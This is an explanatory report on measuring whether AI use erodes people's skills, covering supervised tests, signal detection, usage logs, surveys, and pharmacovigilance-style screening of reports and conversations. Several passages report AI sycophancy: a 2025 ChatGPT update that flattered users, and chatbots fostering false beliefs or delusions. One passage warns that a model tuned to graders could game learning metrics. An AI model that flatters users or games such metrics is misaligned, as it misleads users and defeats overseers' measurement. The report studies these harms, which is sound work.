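Undisclosed AI use can be worse than any of these problems, because it can make a decline look like an improvement. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues, 2026) used the randomly assigned ALEKS PPL questions to compare word problems, which students can paste into a chatbot, with graph problems, which they have to solve by moving things on the screen. Over the eleven quarters after ChatGPT's release, the odds of a correct answer to a word problem, relative to graph problems, fell by 25% in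 supervised tests and rose by 85% in unsupervised tests. For a question that 60% of students used to get right, that would mean about 53% with supervision and 74% without it.

The size of the supervised decline is uncertain, with a margin of error from 2% to 44%. Rismanchian and colleagues did not observe AI use directly and could not link a student's practice to the same student's later score. Successive groups of students took the tests, so the decline looks more like a failure to learn a skill than the loss of one. Four of the five researchers work for McGraw Hill, which owns ALEKS. Still, it is hard to think of anything other than AI that would push supervised and unsupervised results in opposite directions.

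Asking people whether they used AI is a poor substitute for supervising them. Rismanchian and colleagues cite an earlier study of 70 undergraduates in which more than half of those with clear signs of AI use denied it. Heavy users may also be the most tempted to use AI during a test, which would hide skill loss in the group where it is most likely. Designers can't rely on graph problems for long either, because newer AI systems can read images and operate a browser.

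### A temporary dip or a lasting loss

People who lose access to AI may do badly at first because they are rusty or not used to the slower pace. Testing them again after a period of practice without AI can help distinguish this temporary problem from a lasting loss of skill.

Suppose, again with illustrative numbers, that heavy AI users score 0.30 SD below comparable light users on the day they lose access. Both groups then spend ten hours over two weeks on the same practice tasks, without AI, and take an equivalent version of the test. If the gap shrinks to 0.05 SD, most of it was temporary. If it is still 0.25 SD, the loss is more serious, though longer practice might reverse it. The light users have to practise too, because practice helps nearly everyone, so improvement among heavy users would not by itself show that they were regaining lost skill. The test also needs some very hard questions.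 Otherwise light users may reach the maximum score, and the gap will shrink only because they have no room to improve.

A third group, made up of heavy users who stop using AI for the two weeks but are assigned no practice, would show how much recovery comes from time alone. The experiments described so far did not include a practice period. Contractor and Reyes retested people after a week but assigned no practice in between.

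An initial drop in performance can do harm even if people recover quickly. If a hospital's planning software fails, its staff have to make plans that same day with whatever skill they have left. The first test is the better guide to what would happen in an outage, and the second is the better guide to what people could do if they went back to working alone.

### Lost ability or a change in caution

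Many people who work with AI spend much of their time checking its output, and they can start to catch fewer errors for two different reasons. Suppose a programmer reviews 200 pieces of code, half of which contain a planted fault, and marks each one as faulty or sound. The *hit rate* is the share of faulty pieces marked as faulty, and the *false-alarm rate* is the share of sound pieces marked as faulty. Suppose the hit rate drops from 80% to 70% after a year of AI use. The programmer may have become worse at seeing faults, or may see them as well as before but want to be more certain before marking code as faulty.

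Signal detection theory, from psychology, can separate the two. (It is unrelated to the signal detection used in drug safety to screen side-effect reports.) The theory assumes that each piece of code gives the reviewer an impression of how wrong it looks, and that these impressions follow a normal distribution with a higher average for faulty code than for sound code. The distance between the two averages, in standard deviations, is called d′ ("d-prime") and measures ability. The reviewer marks a piece as faulty when the impression exceeds a personal threshold.

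If the threshold lies *k* SD above the average for sound code, the false-alarm rate is Φ(−*k*) and the hit rate is Φ(d′ − *k*), where Φ is again the share of a normal distribution below a given point. Let z be the inverse of Φ, so that z(0.8) is 0.84 because 80% of the distribution lies below 0.84. Subtracting one rate from the other on this scale removes the threshold:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

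The threshold has its own measure, *c* = −½[z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]. A higher *c* means more reluctance to call something faulty.

| Programmer | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d′ | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 80% | 20% | 1.68 | 0 |
| Later, with lost ability | 70% | 30% | 1.05 | 0 |
| Later, with greater caution | 70% | 12% | 1.70 | 0.33 |

In both of the later cases the programmer misses 30 faults in 100, so the immediate damage is the same. But a programmer who has lost ability needs practice, while one who has become more cautious about objecting can still see the faults and may need only different instructions or incentives.

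Reviewers who work with good AI may become more cautious about reporting faults, since it is reasonable to want stronger evidence when faults are rare. A test should therefore contain the same share of faulty items each year, and reviewers should know that share.

d′ also depends on how obvious the faults are. As AI systems improve, their remaining mistakes may become subtler, so a reviewer's d′ on real output could fall with no loss of skill. Planting the same faults each year avoids this by keeping the difficulty constant.

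Short tests of d′ are useful only for group averages. With 100 faulty and 100 sound items, the margin of error around one person's d′ of 1.68 is about 0.4 either way, and with 20 of each it is about 0.9. A perfect hit rate makes z infinite, which analysts usually avoid by adding half a case to each count. The formula also assumes that impressions of faulty and sound code vary by the same amount. Analysts can check this by asking reviewers how confident they are in each answer. The experiments on AI and skill described so far report scores or solve rates, not d′.

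### OpenAI's Learning Outcomes Measurement Suite

In March 2026, OpenAI announced a set of tools for tracking how students learn with ChatGPT over time, which it created with the University of Tartu in Estonia and a Stanford research initiative. The Learning Outcomes Measurement Suite has five components:

- System instructions, which adjust how the model teaches.
- Classifiers, which find "learning moments" in de-identified chats and label features such as engagement and error correction.
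- Quality graders, which score whether the learner achieved the objective in each of those moments and whether the exchange followed good teaching principles.
- Longitudinal graders, which track changes in the same learner's chats, including persistence and strategies for planning and checking work.
- Standardized tests from third parties, which learners take through ChatGPT before, during and after their period of access. These cover general abilities such as critical thinking, creativity and memory.

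Only the tests come close to measuring unaided performance. They could detect a broad change in thinking but may miss the loss of a particular skill such as algebra. OpenAI does not explain in its announcement how it will stop students from consulting another chatbot during the tests. The suite can include school exam scores only where they are available.

The graders measure how people behave while AI is helping them, and that behaviour is ambiguous. OpenAI defines task persistence as how far a learner "sits with and pushes through cognitive challenges", but a student who leaves the chat to work on paper may produce the same record as one who gives up. Product changes can also affect the scores. If OpenAI instructs the model to ask more questions, students will probably reply more and seem more engaged, whether or not they learn more. A new version of a grader could mark the same chat differently,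 so OpenAI would need to regrade a fixed set of old chats with each version to keep the scores comparable.

Chat logs can still be informative. Contractor and Reyes used them to identify students who worked with the AI, had it do the work, or did both. Those who only had it do the work did worst on every unaided measure a week later. But the researchers needed the unaided measures to discover this. The students had also chosen how to use the AI, so their way of using it may not have caused the difference.

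Before chat scores could replace tests, OpenAI would have to show that a change in a student's chat score predicts a change in that student's score on supervised tests taken without AI. A correlation between the two scores at a single point in time would not be enough, because able students probably do well on both. The prediction should also hold for declines as well as gains, and for students whose data OpenAI did not use to build the graders.

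No such results have appeared yet. Apolitical's *AI Leap*, a case study of Estonia's national programme, describes a randomized trial that combines students' chat logs with standardized tests. Its findings are due later in 2026. In November, OpenAI published a report on its education work with governments. According to *OpenAI 교육 AI 보고서* (2026), a Korean summary, the report contained no measured learning outcomes. Axios' *OpenAI tests ChatGPT's human learning impact* had already noted the lack of long-term results when the suite launched.

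Published criticism focuses on who designed the measure. Durham University's *OpenAI says AI is good for learning* notes that OpenAI introduced the suite alongside mixed results from its study-mode trial, and questions the validity of a measure that a company invents to show that its product works. The comment is brief and does not examine the components. RM Compare argues in more detail from Goodhart's law, the idea that a measure becomes less reliable once it becomes a target. "Engagement" could come to mean whatever looks active in a log, even if a student is only clicking through hints. RM Compare wants independent judges to check whether students' work has improved as much as the metrics suggest, which is sensible provided the students do the work without AI.

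Goodhart's law is a serious concern for the suite because OpenAI intends to use the measurements to improve its models. If developers adjust a model until the persistence score rises, they may get a model that helps students persist, or one that produces conversations the grader scores highly, and no one could tell which from the chats alone. OpenAI has some advantages as the designer, since it holds logs that outsiders can't see and has brought in university researchers and third-party tests. But it has a commercial interest in the result and controls much of the data that anyone would need to dispute it.

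In its November report advising governments, OpenAI accepts that account activations, usage and satisfaction are not evidence of learning, and recommends independent evaluations that the supplier cannot veto, according to the Korean summary. School grades would not automatically provide such an evaluation. In a risk assessment that the AI Leap foundation commissioned, the University of Tartu's Centre for Ethics warns that the learning app itself may make assessment less reliable. It would be better for an outside body to give supervised tests to a random sample of users and publish the results whatever they show. That body should keep the questions from OpenAI's developers, so that nobody can tune the model to them.

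## Measuring how much and in what way people use AI

A supervised test shows what people can do without AI. To find out whether AI use has changed that, a monitoring team also has to measure how much each person uses AI, because sorting people into users and non-users is too crude. *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) matched records of 712,930 study submissions to the ChatGPT histories of 408 people who take paid online studies and use ChatGPT at least weekly. Of these people, 68% had used ChatGPT to help with at least one submission, so a yes-or-no measure would class most of them as users. Yet ChatGPT had contributed to only 1% of the submissions, and 5% of the people accounted for 64% of these assisted submissions. If a harm affected only heavy users, comparing users with non-users would dilute the effect,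 because many of the users would have barely used AI.

### What to record

A fuller record of exposure has six parts:

- The amount of use, such as messages, sessions or hours per week.
- The share of a task that the person hands over.
- The kind of help, from an explanation to a complete answer.
- The person's stage of learning, since a request that saves an expert some routine work may cost a beginner the lesson.
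- Dates, including when use began, stopped or changed sharply. Without them, nobody can tell whether a person's scores fell before or after AI use rose.
- The model version and the product's settings, because a system that volunteers complete answers leaves people less to do than one that offers hints.

The model can also change what people ask for. *LLMs as Oracles* (Cheng, Lam and colleagues, 2026) analysed a three-week experiment that randomly assigned people to different chatbots. Those with a sycophantic chatbot, one that flatters and agrees with its users, turned to it more for judgments and decisions. A model update could therefore change people's exposure even if they sent the same number of messages.

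Message counts alone don't measure how much work people hand over to AI. In an invented example, two equally experienced programmers, Anna and Ben, each come across 20 faults in a week and send 40 messages to the same assistant. Anna pastes in every fault, asks for a fix, and sends a second message to have the assistant apply it. Ben fixes 12 faults by himself. For each of the other eight, he sends five messages asking what an error means or where to look next, and then writes the fix. Anna has handed over all of her debugging, while Ben has handed over none. An analysis based on message counts would give them the same dose, even though Anna would be 0.4 SD below Ben after a year under the illustrative hypothesis from earlier.

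The share of a task that someone hands over to AI is hard to judge from the finished work. *Offloading Score* (Padmakumar, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) estimates it from recordings of keystrokes, clicks and screenshots. Software divides the recording into steps, and a language model estimates how many steps an average person would have needed without AI. If the task took *n* steps with AI and would have taken *m* without it, the offloading score is (*m* − *n*)/*m*. A task that took six steps instead of ten would score 0.4.

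Padmakumar and colleagues tested the score on 40 freelance programmers, expecting those in a hurry to rely more on AI. Programmers with one hour for a task averaged 0.45, and those with four hours averaged 0.31. The two groups' ratings of their own mental load hardly differed. However, the score counts steps without accounting for their difficulty or the user's expertise. Some programmers with fairly high scores also understood their code well, apparently because they had used AI to learn about unfamiliar tasks. The kind of help people get from AI therefore needs a separate measure.

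### Full answers and later scores

Maier, Schwabe and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Against Deskilling*, recorded the kind of help participants received on each problem in an experiment with 704 British adults. Everyone practised ten fraction problems and then took a six-question test without AI. A control group of 146 practised alone, and the other 558 had an AI assistant that gave a full answer only when explicitly asked.

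A classifier sorted requests into three levels: guidance, intermediate results and full answers. For ¾ + ⅙, guidance might be to find a common denominator, an intermediate result would be that ¾ equals 9/12, and the full answer is 11/12. Each problem was labeled with the highest level of help the person had requested. The classifier made no mistakes on 198 test conversations, but these were synthetic and probably tidier than real ones.

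Maier and colleagues randomly chose who would receive *metacognitive feedback*, which encourages people to think about their own learning. After each problem, the feedback described how the person had used the assistant, what that meant for their practice, and what to notice next time. The researchers also randomly chose who would earn fewer points if they requested more help.

Because people were assigned to groups at random, differences between the groups are good evidence of cause and effect. People with feedback took full answers on about 12% of practice problems, compared with 16% for those without it, and got about 66% of the test questions right, compared with 60%. The evidence for better test scores is modest, because the improvement passed the one-sided test that the researchers had specified in advance, but the usual 95% margin of error just includes no effect. The points system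 made people use the assistant less without improving their scores, which is another reason not to rely on the amount of use. Having the assistant made no clear difference to scores. People who had it with neither feedback nor the points system scored 62%, against 65% for the control group. Maier and colleagues suggest that this was because their assistant did not volunteer full answers.

Each 10-percentage-point increase in the share of problems on which a person took the full answer was associated with 32% lower odds of getting a later test question right. This does not establish that taking answers lowered scores, because people chose when to take them. Those with less confidence in their ability took more answers and also scored lower. The analysis adjusted for confidence but not for earlier skill at fractions.

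The randomised result offers a rough check on this association. Feedback reduced answer-taking by about 5 percentage points, which should have raised the odds of a correct test answer by about 21% if the association were entirely causal. The odds rose by 51%, with a margin of error from a 2% fall to a 133% rise, so the experiment can't show whether the association exaggerates the effect of answer-taking. Feedback may also have helped in other ways, such as by making people concentrate.

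People who had just taken a full answer took another on the next problem in 69.7% of cases without feedback and 55.9% with it. This exploratory comparison is weaker than the main results because it covers only people who had just taken an answer, and feedback may have changed who those people were. Still, it suggests recording sequences of requests as well as totals. A yes-or-no measure of whether people used the assistant would have missed the change, because 67% of people given only feedback used it at least once, compared with 69% of people given neither feedback nor the points system.

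### Logs, device records, surveys and diaries

Maier and colleagues could record everything because they built the assistant themselves. A team that monitors ordinary use has to combine incomplete sources.

| Source | What it records well | Main gaps |
|---|---|---|
| Provider logs | Time, wording and model version of each message | Other companies' products; who is typing; work outside the chat |
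| Device records | Several products and the work around them | Other devices and, in browser records, phone apps |
| Surveys | Any product, and the reasons for using it | Exact amounts; use that people forget or hide |
| Diaries | Purpose and context, soon after use | Missed entries; people may change their habits because of the diary |

One company's logs rarely cover all of a person's AI use. Among the people who gave their ChatGPT histories to Sehgal and colleagues, 76.5% also used another AI service more than once a month. If someone switched from ChatGPT to Gemini, ChatGPT's logs would look the same as if that person had stopped using AI. If the person's skill kept falling, an analyst might wrongly conclude that stopping AI use does not help.

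AI inside other software is even easier to miss. For *How People Use ChatGPT*, Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026) collected complete histories from 1,252 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. They note that their data leave out people who reach AI mainly through WhatsApp, search engines or Gemini. People may read an AI summary above their search results, or accept a sentence that a word processor suggests, without thinking of it as using AI. Surveys should therefore ask about each kind of product by name. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) covers chatbots, AI search summaries and smart devices separately.

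An account may also have more than one user. In a study of teachers in Sierra Leone, *Could AI Leapfrog the Web?* (2025), 40% of those surveyed at the end said they had shared their phones so that other teachers could use the chatbot. The logs would then overstate the owner's use and miss the borrower's. When people don't log in, it is also hard to tell whether two conversations came from the same person. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) compares logs from Microsoft's Bing Copilot, which identify people by logins and cookies, with a public dataset that identifies them by scrambled internet addresses, a far less reliable method.

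Diaries can record why someone wanted help. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026) describes a browser extension that asked people to reflect immediately after an AI conversation and again after a related email. Only eight people tried it, for two weeks. Diaries may alter what they measure. Maier and colleagues reduced how often people took answers from AI by describing their AI use to them, and asking people every day what they delegated could have a similar effect. A team could check for this by giving the diary to a random half of participants and comparing both halves' logs.

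### What people say and what logs show

People are poor at estimating their own use. *A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Discrepancies* (Parry, Davidson and colleagues, 2021) combined 106 results on digital media and found only a moderate correlation between self-reported and logged use. For AI, the correlation was 0.329 in a study of 90 days of desktop browsing history, described in beSpacific's blog post *AI is not popular, and AI users are unpleasant asshats*. However, *Reported vs. Logged ChatGPT Use*, a master's thesis by Voncken (2025), concludes that surveys give a workable indication of how much groups use ChatGPT, and that logs add detail about how they use it.

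People seem to find it especially hard to report what kinds of help they ask AI for. Cheng and colleagues asked 52 people how they used AI for personal questions and analysed 140,834 of their messages. Only 12 people correctly named their most frequent type of request. Participants tended to overestimate how often they asked for help thinking something through and underestimate how often they asked the AI what to think or do. Some of the mismatch may come from errors in the classifier used to label the messages, which agreed only imperfectly with human judges. If people misreport their use of AI for work in the same way, though, surveys would undercount the kind of use that experiments link to lower scores.

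People's forecasts of their own AI use are unreliable too. Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *The efficiency-gain illusion*, asked one group whether they would use AI for various simple tasks and gave the same tasks to another group. The first group said they would use AI for 33% of the tasks, and the second actually used it for 47%.

Some people also conceal their use. In *Secret Use of Large Language Model (LLM)* (2024), 62% of 180 users said they had hidden it at some time. But concealment may not be the main reason surveys underestimate use. Sehgal and colleagues also surveyed 2,500 online workers. Of the 504 they asked directly, 11% said they had ever used AI to help with a study. The rest answered by a method that hid individual answers, and the estimate for them was 14%, a difference that could be chance. About 63% of the sample used ChatGPT weekly. If those people had behaved like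 the 408 whose histories the researchers saw, at least 43% of the whole sample would have used AI on a study.

Forgetting or different ideas of what counts as help could explain much of the gap. The logs may also overstate how many people had *ever* used AI. People had made an average of about 1,750 submissions each, so even a rare classification error could mislabel a non-user as a user.

### How errors in dose distort an effect

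Random error in measuring AI use usually makes its effect look smaller. Suppose the true effect of weekly AI use on a test score is a slope of −4 points per 10 hours. True use has an SD of 5 hours across people, and the random error in their reports also has an SD of 5 hours. The variance (the square of the SD) of reported use is then 25 + 25 = 50. The share of this variance that reflects real differences between people is the measure's *reliability*, here 25/50 = 0.5.

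People who report 10 hours more than average include real heavy users and others who happened to overestimate. Their true use is on average only 5 hours above the mean, so their scores are 2 points lower instead of 4. A simple regression, which fits a straight line to scores and reported doses, would find a slope of about −2:

estimated slope ≈ reliability × true slope

A larger sample gives a more precise estimate of the wrong slope but doesn't remove this bias. The team can correct the slope by measuring reliability in a smaller group with complete logs and dividing the slope by that reliability, which gives −2/0.5 = −4. Even then, the team would need about twice as many people to detect the effect as it would with a perfect measure.

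Reliability, the square of the correlation between measured and true dose, can be much lower than 0.5. If the browsing records in the study that beSpacific describes were perfect, and the errors in self-reports were random, the reliability of the self-reports would be 0.329², or about 0.11, and a slope of −4 would appear as roughly −0.4. The records left out phones, so the actual reliability is probably higher. Still, a survey that finds little difference between light and heavy users is weak evidence that heavy use is safe.

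Non-random errors in reported use can make an effect look larger or smaller than it is. If everyone reported half their true hours, a slope of −4 would double to −8. *Examining measurement discrepancies in adolescent screen media activity* compared the self-reports of 495 adolescents with tracking data from their phones. Those with higher vocabulary scores were less likely to under-report their social media use. If the same were true of AI, people with low test scores would look like lighter users than they were, which could hide a real harm. Dose-response analysis, which estimates how an outcome changes with the amount of exposure, therefore requires knowing what kind of error the exposure measure contains.

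### Clio and the link to test scores

Providers have the most detailed logs, but the messages are private and far too numerous for staff to read. Anthropic's Clio (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) uses AI models to summarize them. A model first notes features of each conversation, such as its topic, and leaves out private details. Software then groups similar conversations into clusters, and a model writes a title and summary for each. Clio discards clusters with too few accounts or conversations; *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a paper about extracting private information from such summaries, gives fewer than 50 chats as an example. Finally, a model removes any cluster whose summary still contains private information.

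Clio can count the conversations in each cluster and show how quickly the cluster is growing, which languages people use and how long their conversations are. Unlike classifiers that search chats for a known harm, it can find patterns nobody thought to look for. With a suitable question, it could probably also estimate how many debugging conversations include a request for a complete fix. An analysis of 100,000 conversations cost about $49, so a provider could repeat it often. Clio sorted 19,476 synthetic conversations into broad topics with 94% accuracy, but kinds of help may be harder to classify than topics. The published results also exclude business customers, including many professional programmers.

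Even a perfect summary could not show whether the people who delegate most are losing skill. Suppose requests for complete fixes rose from 30% to 40% of debugging conversations in a year, while average scores on a debugging test fell. The people who asked for fixes might have got worse, or their scores might have held steady while other people's fell for an unrelated reason. The totals would be the same in both cases, and the summaries deliberately omit the identities researchers would need to match them to test results. Clio also counts conversations rather than people, so a few heavy users could account for the whole increase.

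Researchers need each participant's consent to link records of how much they use AI to data on outcomes. A provider can link these through its own user accounts. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), for example, linked survey answers to internal user identifiers. Outside researchers can ask people to donate their usage histories. Participants in *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) used their right under European data protection law to obtain their ChatGPT data, then answered a survey.

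Researchers who want to link people's AI use to outcomes such as exam results have to plan for this before they collect the data. *How Students (Really) Use ChatGPT* (2025) analysed the full ChatGPT histories of 36 undergraduates but kept no record of which history belonged to which student. This protects the students' privacy, but nobody can add their exam results later.

Researchers don't always need to see the conversations. In Cheng and colleagues' study, participants uploaded their chat histories to a tool that used Google's Gemini to label each message. They then gave the researchers a file of labels, dates and totals that contained no message text. A skill study could use the same method to link each person's test score to the share of their requests each week that asked for a complete fix.

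People who agree to have their data linked may differ from those who refuse. In *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025), people who donated their chat histories had used chatbots for longer than people who did not, and disclosed more about themselves. Of 767 people who had already donated ChatGPT histories, only 425 also gave Sehgal and colleagues their study records, but those who declined used ChatGPT about as much each day as those who agreed. A monitoring team should also offer the skill test to people who refuse the link, so it can at least check whether their scores differ.

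## Screening user reports and conversation logs for early signals

Linking people's test scores to their usage records requires time, money and every participant's consent, so a monitoring team needs an easier way to decide where to look first. It can search two existing sources of data, user complaints and the conversation logs that AI companies keep. Drug regulators have searched complaints for unexpected side effects for decades, and AI companies have started to search conversations with classifiers, but skill erosion is hard to detect with either method.

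### How regulators search reports

Each report in a drug regulator's database names a drug and a suspected side effect. The regulator can't work out how often a drug causes harm without knowing how many people take it, but it can check whether one suspected side effect makes up an unusually large share of that drug's reports. Statisticians call this *disproportionality analysis*.

Imagine a similar database for AI products, with 10,000 reports, 2,000 of them about product A. (All the numbers are invented.)

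| | Reports of lost ability | All other reports | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product A | *a* = 40 | *b* = 1,960 | 2,000 |
| Other AI products | *c* = 60 | *d* = 7,940 | 8,000 |

The *proportional reporting ratio* (PRR) divides the complaint's share of the reports about product A by its share of the reports about other products:

PRR = [*a*/(*a* + *b*)] / [*c*/(*c* + *d*)] = 2% / 0.75% = 2.67

The *reporting odds ratio* (ROR) uses odds instead of shares:

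ROR = (*a*/*b*) / (*c*/*d*) = *ad*/*bc* = (40 × 7,940) / (1,960 × 60) = 2.70

The two ratios are close when the complaint is rare. Analysts calculate a confidence interval for the ROR from its natural logarithm, which has a standard error of √(1/*a* + 1/*b* + 1/*c* + 1/*d*). *Infectious Complications and Toxicities of the Teclistamab Plus Daratumumab Combination*, a study of a cancer treatment, uses this method. For product A, the standard error is 0.206 and the 95% confidence interval for the ROR is 1.80 to 4.04.

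Regulators then apply a threshold. Evans, Waller and Davis (2001), in *Use of proportional reporting ratios (PRRs) for signal generation*, tried the PRR on newly marketed drugs in the British database. They required at least three reports, a PRR of at least 2, and a chi-squared value of at least 4. Chi-squared measures how far the counts are from what chance would produce. Product A passes easily, with a chi-squared of about 25. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) also screens its database with the PRR, and calls the results "signals of disproportionate reporting". The term is careful because the analysis shows only that people report something unusually often.

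Small counts need extra care. A database with hundreds of products and hundreds of kinds of complaint has tens of thousands of combinations to check, and chance will make some of the rare ones look alarming. Suppose a product has so few reports that we would expect only 0.1 of them to mention lost ability, and one does. That is ten times the expected number, but it is still a single report. *Bayesian shrinkage* deals with this by starting from the assumption that nothing unusual is happening and moving away from it only as reports accumulate. A simple version adds half a report to both counts:

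shrunk ratio = (observed + 0.5) / (expected + 0.5)

The ratio for the single report is now 1.5/0.6 = 2.5 instead of 10. Product A's ratio falls only from 40/20 = 2 to 40.5/20.5 = 1.98. The expected number is 20 because product A has 2,000 reports, and reports of lost ability make up 1% of the whole database. Product A's ratio is lower than its PRR because the expected number comes from the whole database, including product A's own reports. The Uppsala Monitoring Centre uses a measure of this type, the *information component*, which is the base-2 logarithm of such a ratio.

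### Why the ratio is not a risk

A PRR of 2.67 means that lost ability makes up 2.67 times as large a share of product A's reports as of the other products' reports, not that product A's users are 2.67 times as likely to lose a skill. Suppose product A has 100 million users and the other products have 100 million between them. Product A then receives 0.4 reports of lost ability per million users, and the others receive 0.6. Product A's PRR is high despite this lower rate because its users report so few other problems.

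The ratio can also change when users' skills haven't. If product A's developer fixed enough bugs to halve the other complaints, the PRR would rise to 5.2 with no increase in reports of lost ability. If an outage brought in 4,000 reports, the PRR would drop to 0.9 and the signal would disappear.

*Conducting and interpreting disproportionality analyses derived from spontaneous reporting systems* reports moderate to weak correlations between these ratios for drugs and the relative risks that proper studies later measured. The comparisons covered only favourable cases, namely objective reactions that doctors could predict from how the drug works and would not confuse with the patient's illness, and loss of skill has none of these features.

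### Why reports would miss skill erosion

A user report, like an entry in an incident database, depends on somebody noticing a problem and suspecting its cause. Even a programmer who notices that their debugging has got worse could just as easily blame age, tiredness or a new job. If the report doesn't say when the decline began, readers can't check whether it started before or after the AI use.

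Disproportionality analysis also needs products that don't cause the problem, for comparison. Most drugs don't damage the liver, so one that does will stand out. But if all chatbots erode skill to the same degree, their ratios will all be close to 1, and the analysis will find nothing however large the harm is. Adding other kinds of software to the database would help, though people probably complain about spreadsheets and chatbots in different ways.

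Publicity changes what people report. A news story about one company's chatbot can prompt its users to report the same problem, and raise its ratio for months. News coverage also favours dramatic harms. Open Forum's *AI chatbots and mental health* describes an analysis of 71 news articles about 36 mental health crises linked to chatbots, which found that coverage concentrated heavily on suicide and hospitalization. People who learn about AI harms from the news are unlikely to think of a decline in their mental arithmetic as one.

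The last difficulty is that people often lose skills for reasons unrelated to AI. Drug regulators had the same problem with rofecoxib (Vioxx), a painkiller that Merck withdrew in 2004 after a randomized trial found that it roughly doubled the risk of heart attacks and strokes. Many of the people taking it were older and had arthritis, and heart attacks were already common among them. A doctor with 50 such patients might normally see one heart attack among them every two years. If the drug doubled the risk, the doctor would see two, which would be unsurprising and give little reason to file a report. The trial could detect the difference because it counted heart attacks in people with and without the drug, whether or not anybody suspected the drug.

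Reports work much better for rare events that closely follow a known exposure. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart, after COVID-19 vaccination. Doctors noticed individual cases, and later analysis of the American reporting database helped show that the extra risk was mainly in younger men. Skill erosion is slow and widespread, so it resembles the heart attacks more than the myocarditis.

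### Proposals to adapt the method to AI

The idea of monitoring AI after release, as is done with drugs, is several years old. In 2024, *Algorithmovigilance, Lessons From Pharmacovigilance*, by Balendran and colleagues, discussed which drug-safety concepts could help hospitals and companies monitor AI in healthcare. Later proposals include more detail about what to collect.

*Aggregated individual reporting*, which Dai and colleagues first proposed in 2025, would let anyone affected by a particular AI system report a bad experience. The developer, a customer such as a hospital, or an outside body would combine the reports over time and act when they revealed a pattern. Unlike the incident databases described earlier, which mostly collect news stories about any AI system, each scheme would cover only one system. Dai and colleagues know of no public scheme of this kind in mainstream use for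 AI. The closest thing to a trial used clinicians' comments about an AI scribe, a program that writes up medical appointments. Researchers grouped the comments by topic and found kinds of error that might endanger patients. Clinicians could see these errors on the page, however, so the trial provides little evidence about harms that people don't notice.

Two episodes from 2025 suggest that the speed of a harm affects the response to it. In April, an update made ChatGPT flatter its users excessively. Complaints spread on social media, and OpenAI withdrew the update about a week later. Around the same time, people on Reddit described relatives who had developed spiritual delusions over weeks of conversation with ChatGPT, but these reports led to no similarly decisive response. Dai and colleagues point out that the second problem was harder to fix, and they suspect that separate personal stories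 were less persuasive than many similar posts. Another likely reason is that an update lets millions of people make the same before-and-after comparison, which a slow change does not allow.

Angioni and Di Bello (2026), in *Clinical artificial intelligence as a cognitive intervention*, propose a way to detect harm without relying on complaints. They define a *cognitive adverse event* as a measurable change in a clinician's decision-making that results from using AI and makes a poor decision more likely, even if the AI's output was correct. Their four-level scale runs from a brief distortion that the clinician soon corrects to dependence across a whole team, such as a lasting decline in doctors' ability to come up with possible diagnoses by themselves. To detect these events, the software would briefly withhold the AI's answer and ask the clinician for a diagnosis first, both in risky cases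 and in a random sample of routine ones.

The random sample is the most useful part of the proposal for skill erosion. Like the random AI-free tasks described earlier, it would measure unaided performance on real work, and the hospital would know how many cases it had sampled. Doctors would need to be able to skip the question in an emergency. Those most dependent on AI might skip it most often, so Angioni and Di Bello would record every skip. Their article is an opinion piece, and they describe their indicators as candidates for future studies rather than validated measures.

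*Digital Adverse Events* proposes a broader category, covering any unintended negative effect on thinking, emotion, behaviour, relationships or mental health that is "temporally associated" with using a digital system. It includes over-reliance on AI for knowledge, which is close to skill erosion. But a loss that takes years is hard to link in time to anything, so reports under this definition would probably also be skewed toward sudden crises.

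Practice is well behind these proposals, even for more visible harms. *Safety Mechanisms and Risk Mitigation in Generative AI Mental Health Chatbots*, a review of trials and other studies, found only two that reported a formal process for monitoring adverse events, and none that defined what an adverse event was. *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting* found cases by searching health records, but this is unlikely to work for skill erosion because, unlike psychosis, losing a skill such as long division doesn't bring people to a doctor. No published study appears to have run a disproportionality analysis on reports of skills lost to AI.

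### Searching the conversations themselves

Conversation logs can show signs of harm even when no one complains. The largest published search for a subtle harm is *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study from Anthropic and two academic groups. The researchers searched a random sample of 1,499,397 conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025 for ones that might lead people to believe something false, adopt value judgments that weren't their own, or act against their own values. They call this *disempowerment potential* because a transcript rarely shows what a person went on to believe or do.

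A small model first discarded conversations with little relevance, leaving 110,233, or about 7%. A larger model then rated each of these, from none to severe, for each kind of potential and for four conditions that might make it worse, including dependence on the AI. Finally, Anthropic's Clio grouped and summarized the results.

Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, severe potential for false beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. The other two kinds each appeared in more than one in 10,000. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle but in fewer than 1% of those about software development, which made up about 40% of all use. Even rates this low could matter at scale, since 0.076% of conversations would be 76,000 a day for a chatbot with 100 million daily conversations.

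Because Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations for only a limited time, Sharma and colleagues looked for a trend by classifying more than 500,000 conversations from late 2024 to late 2025 that users had marked with a thumbs up or thumbs down. The share with moderate or severe disempowerment potential rose over the period, with a sharp increase around June 2025, but stayed below 10%. It also rose within the riskiest topics, so a shift in what people talked about can't explain all of the increase.

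However, a change in who leaves ratings might explain the rise. As models make fewer obvious mistakes, fewer people will give a thumbs down for one, so every other kind of conversation will make up a larger share of the rated ones. The same distortion raises a PRR when a developer fixes bugs. Sharma and colleagues list several other possible explanations, including that users have become more willing to reveal personal problems, and they do not attribute the rise to any one cause.

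The ratings also provide some of the best evidence that complaints miss harm users don't notice. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for harm received a higher proportion of thumbs up than average, as did those in which the user seemed to have accepted a false belief. Ratings fell below average when users recognized the harm, having acted on the AI's advice and regretted it, for instance by sending a message it had written for them.

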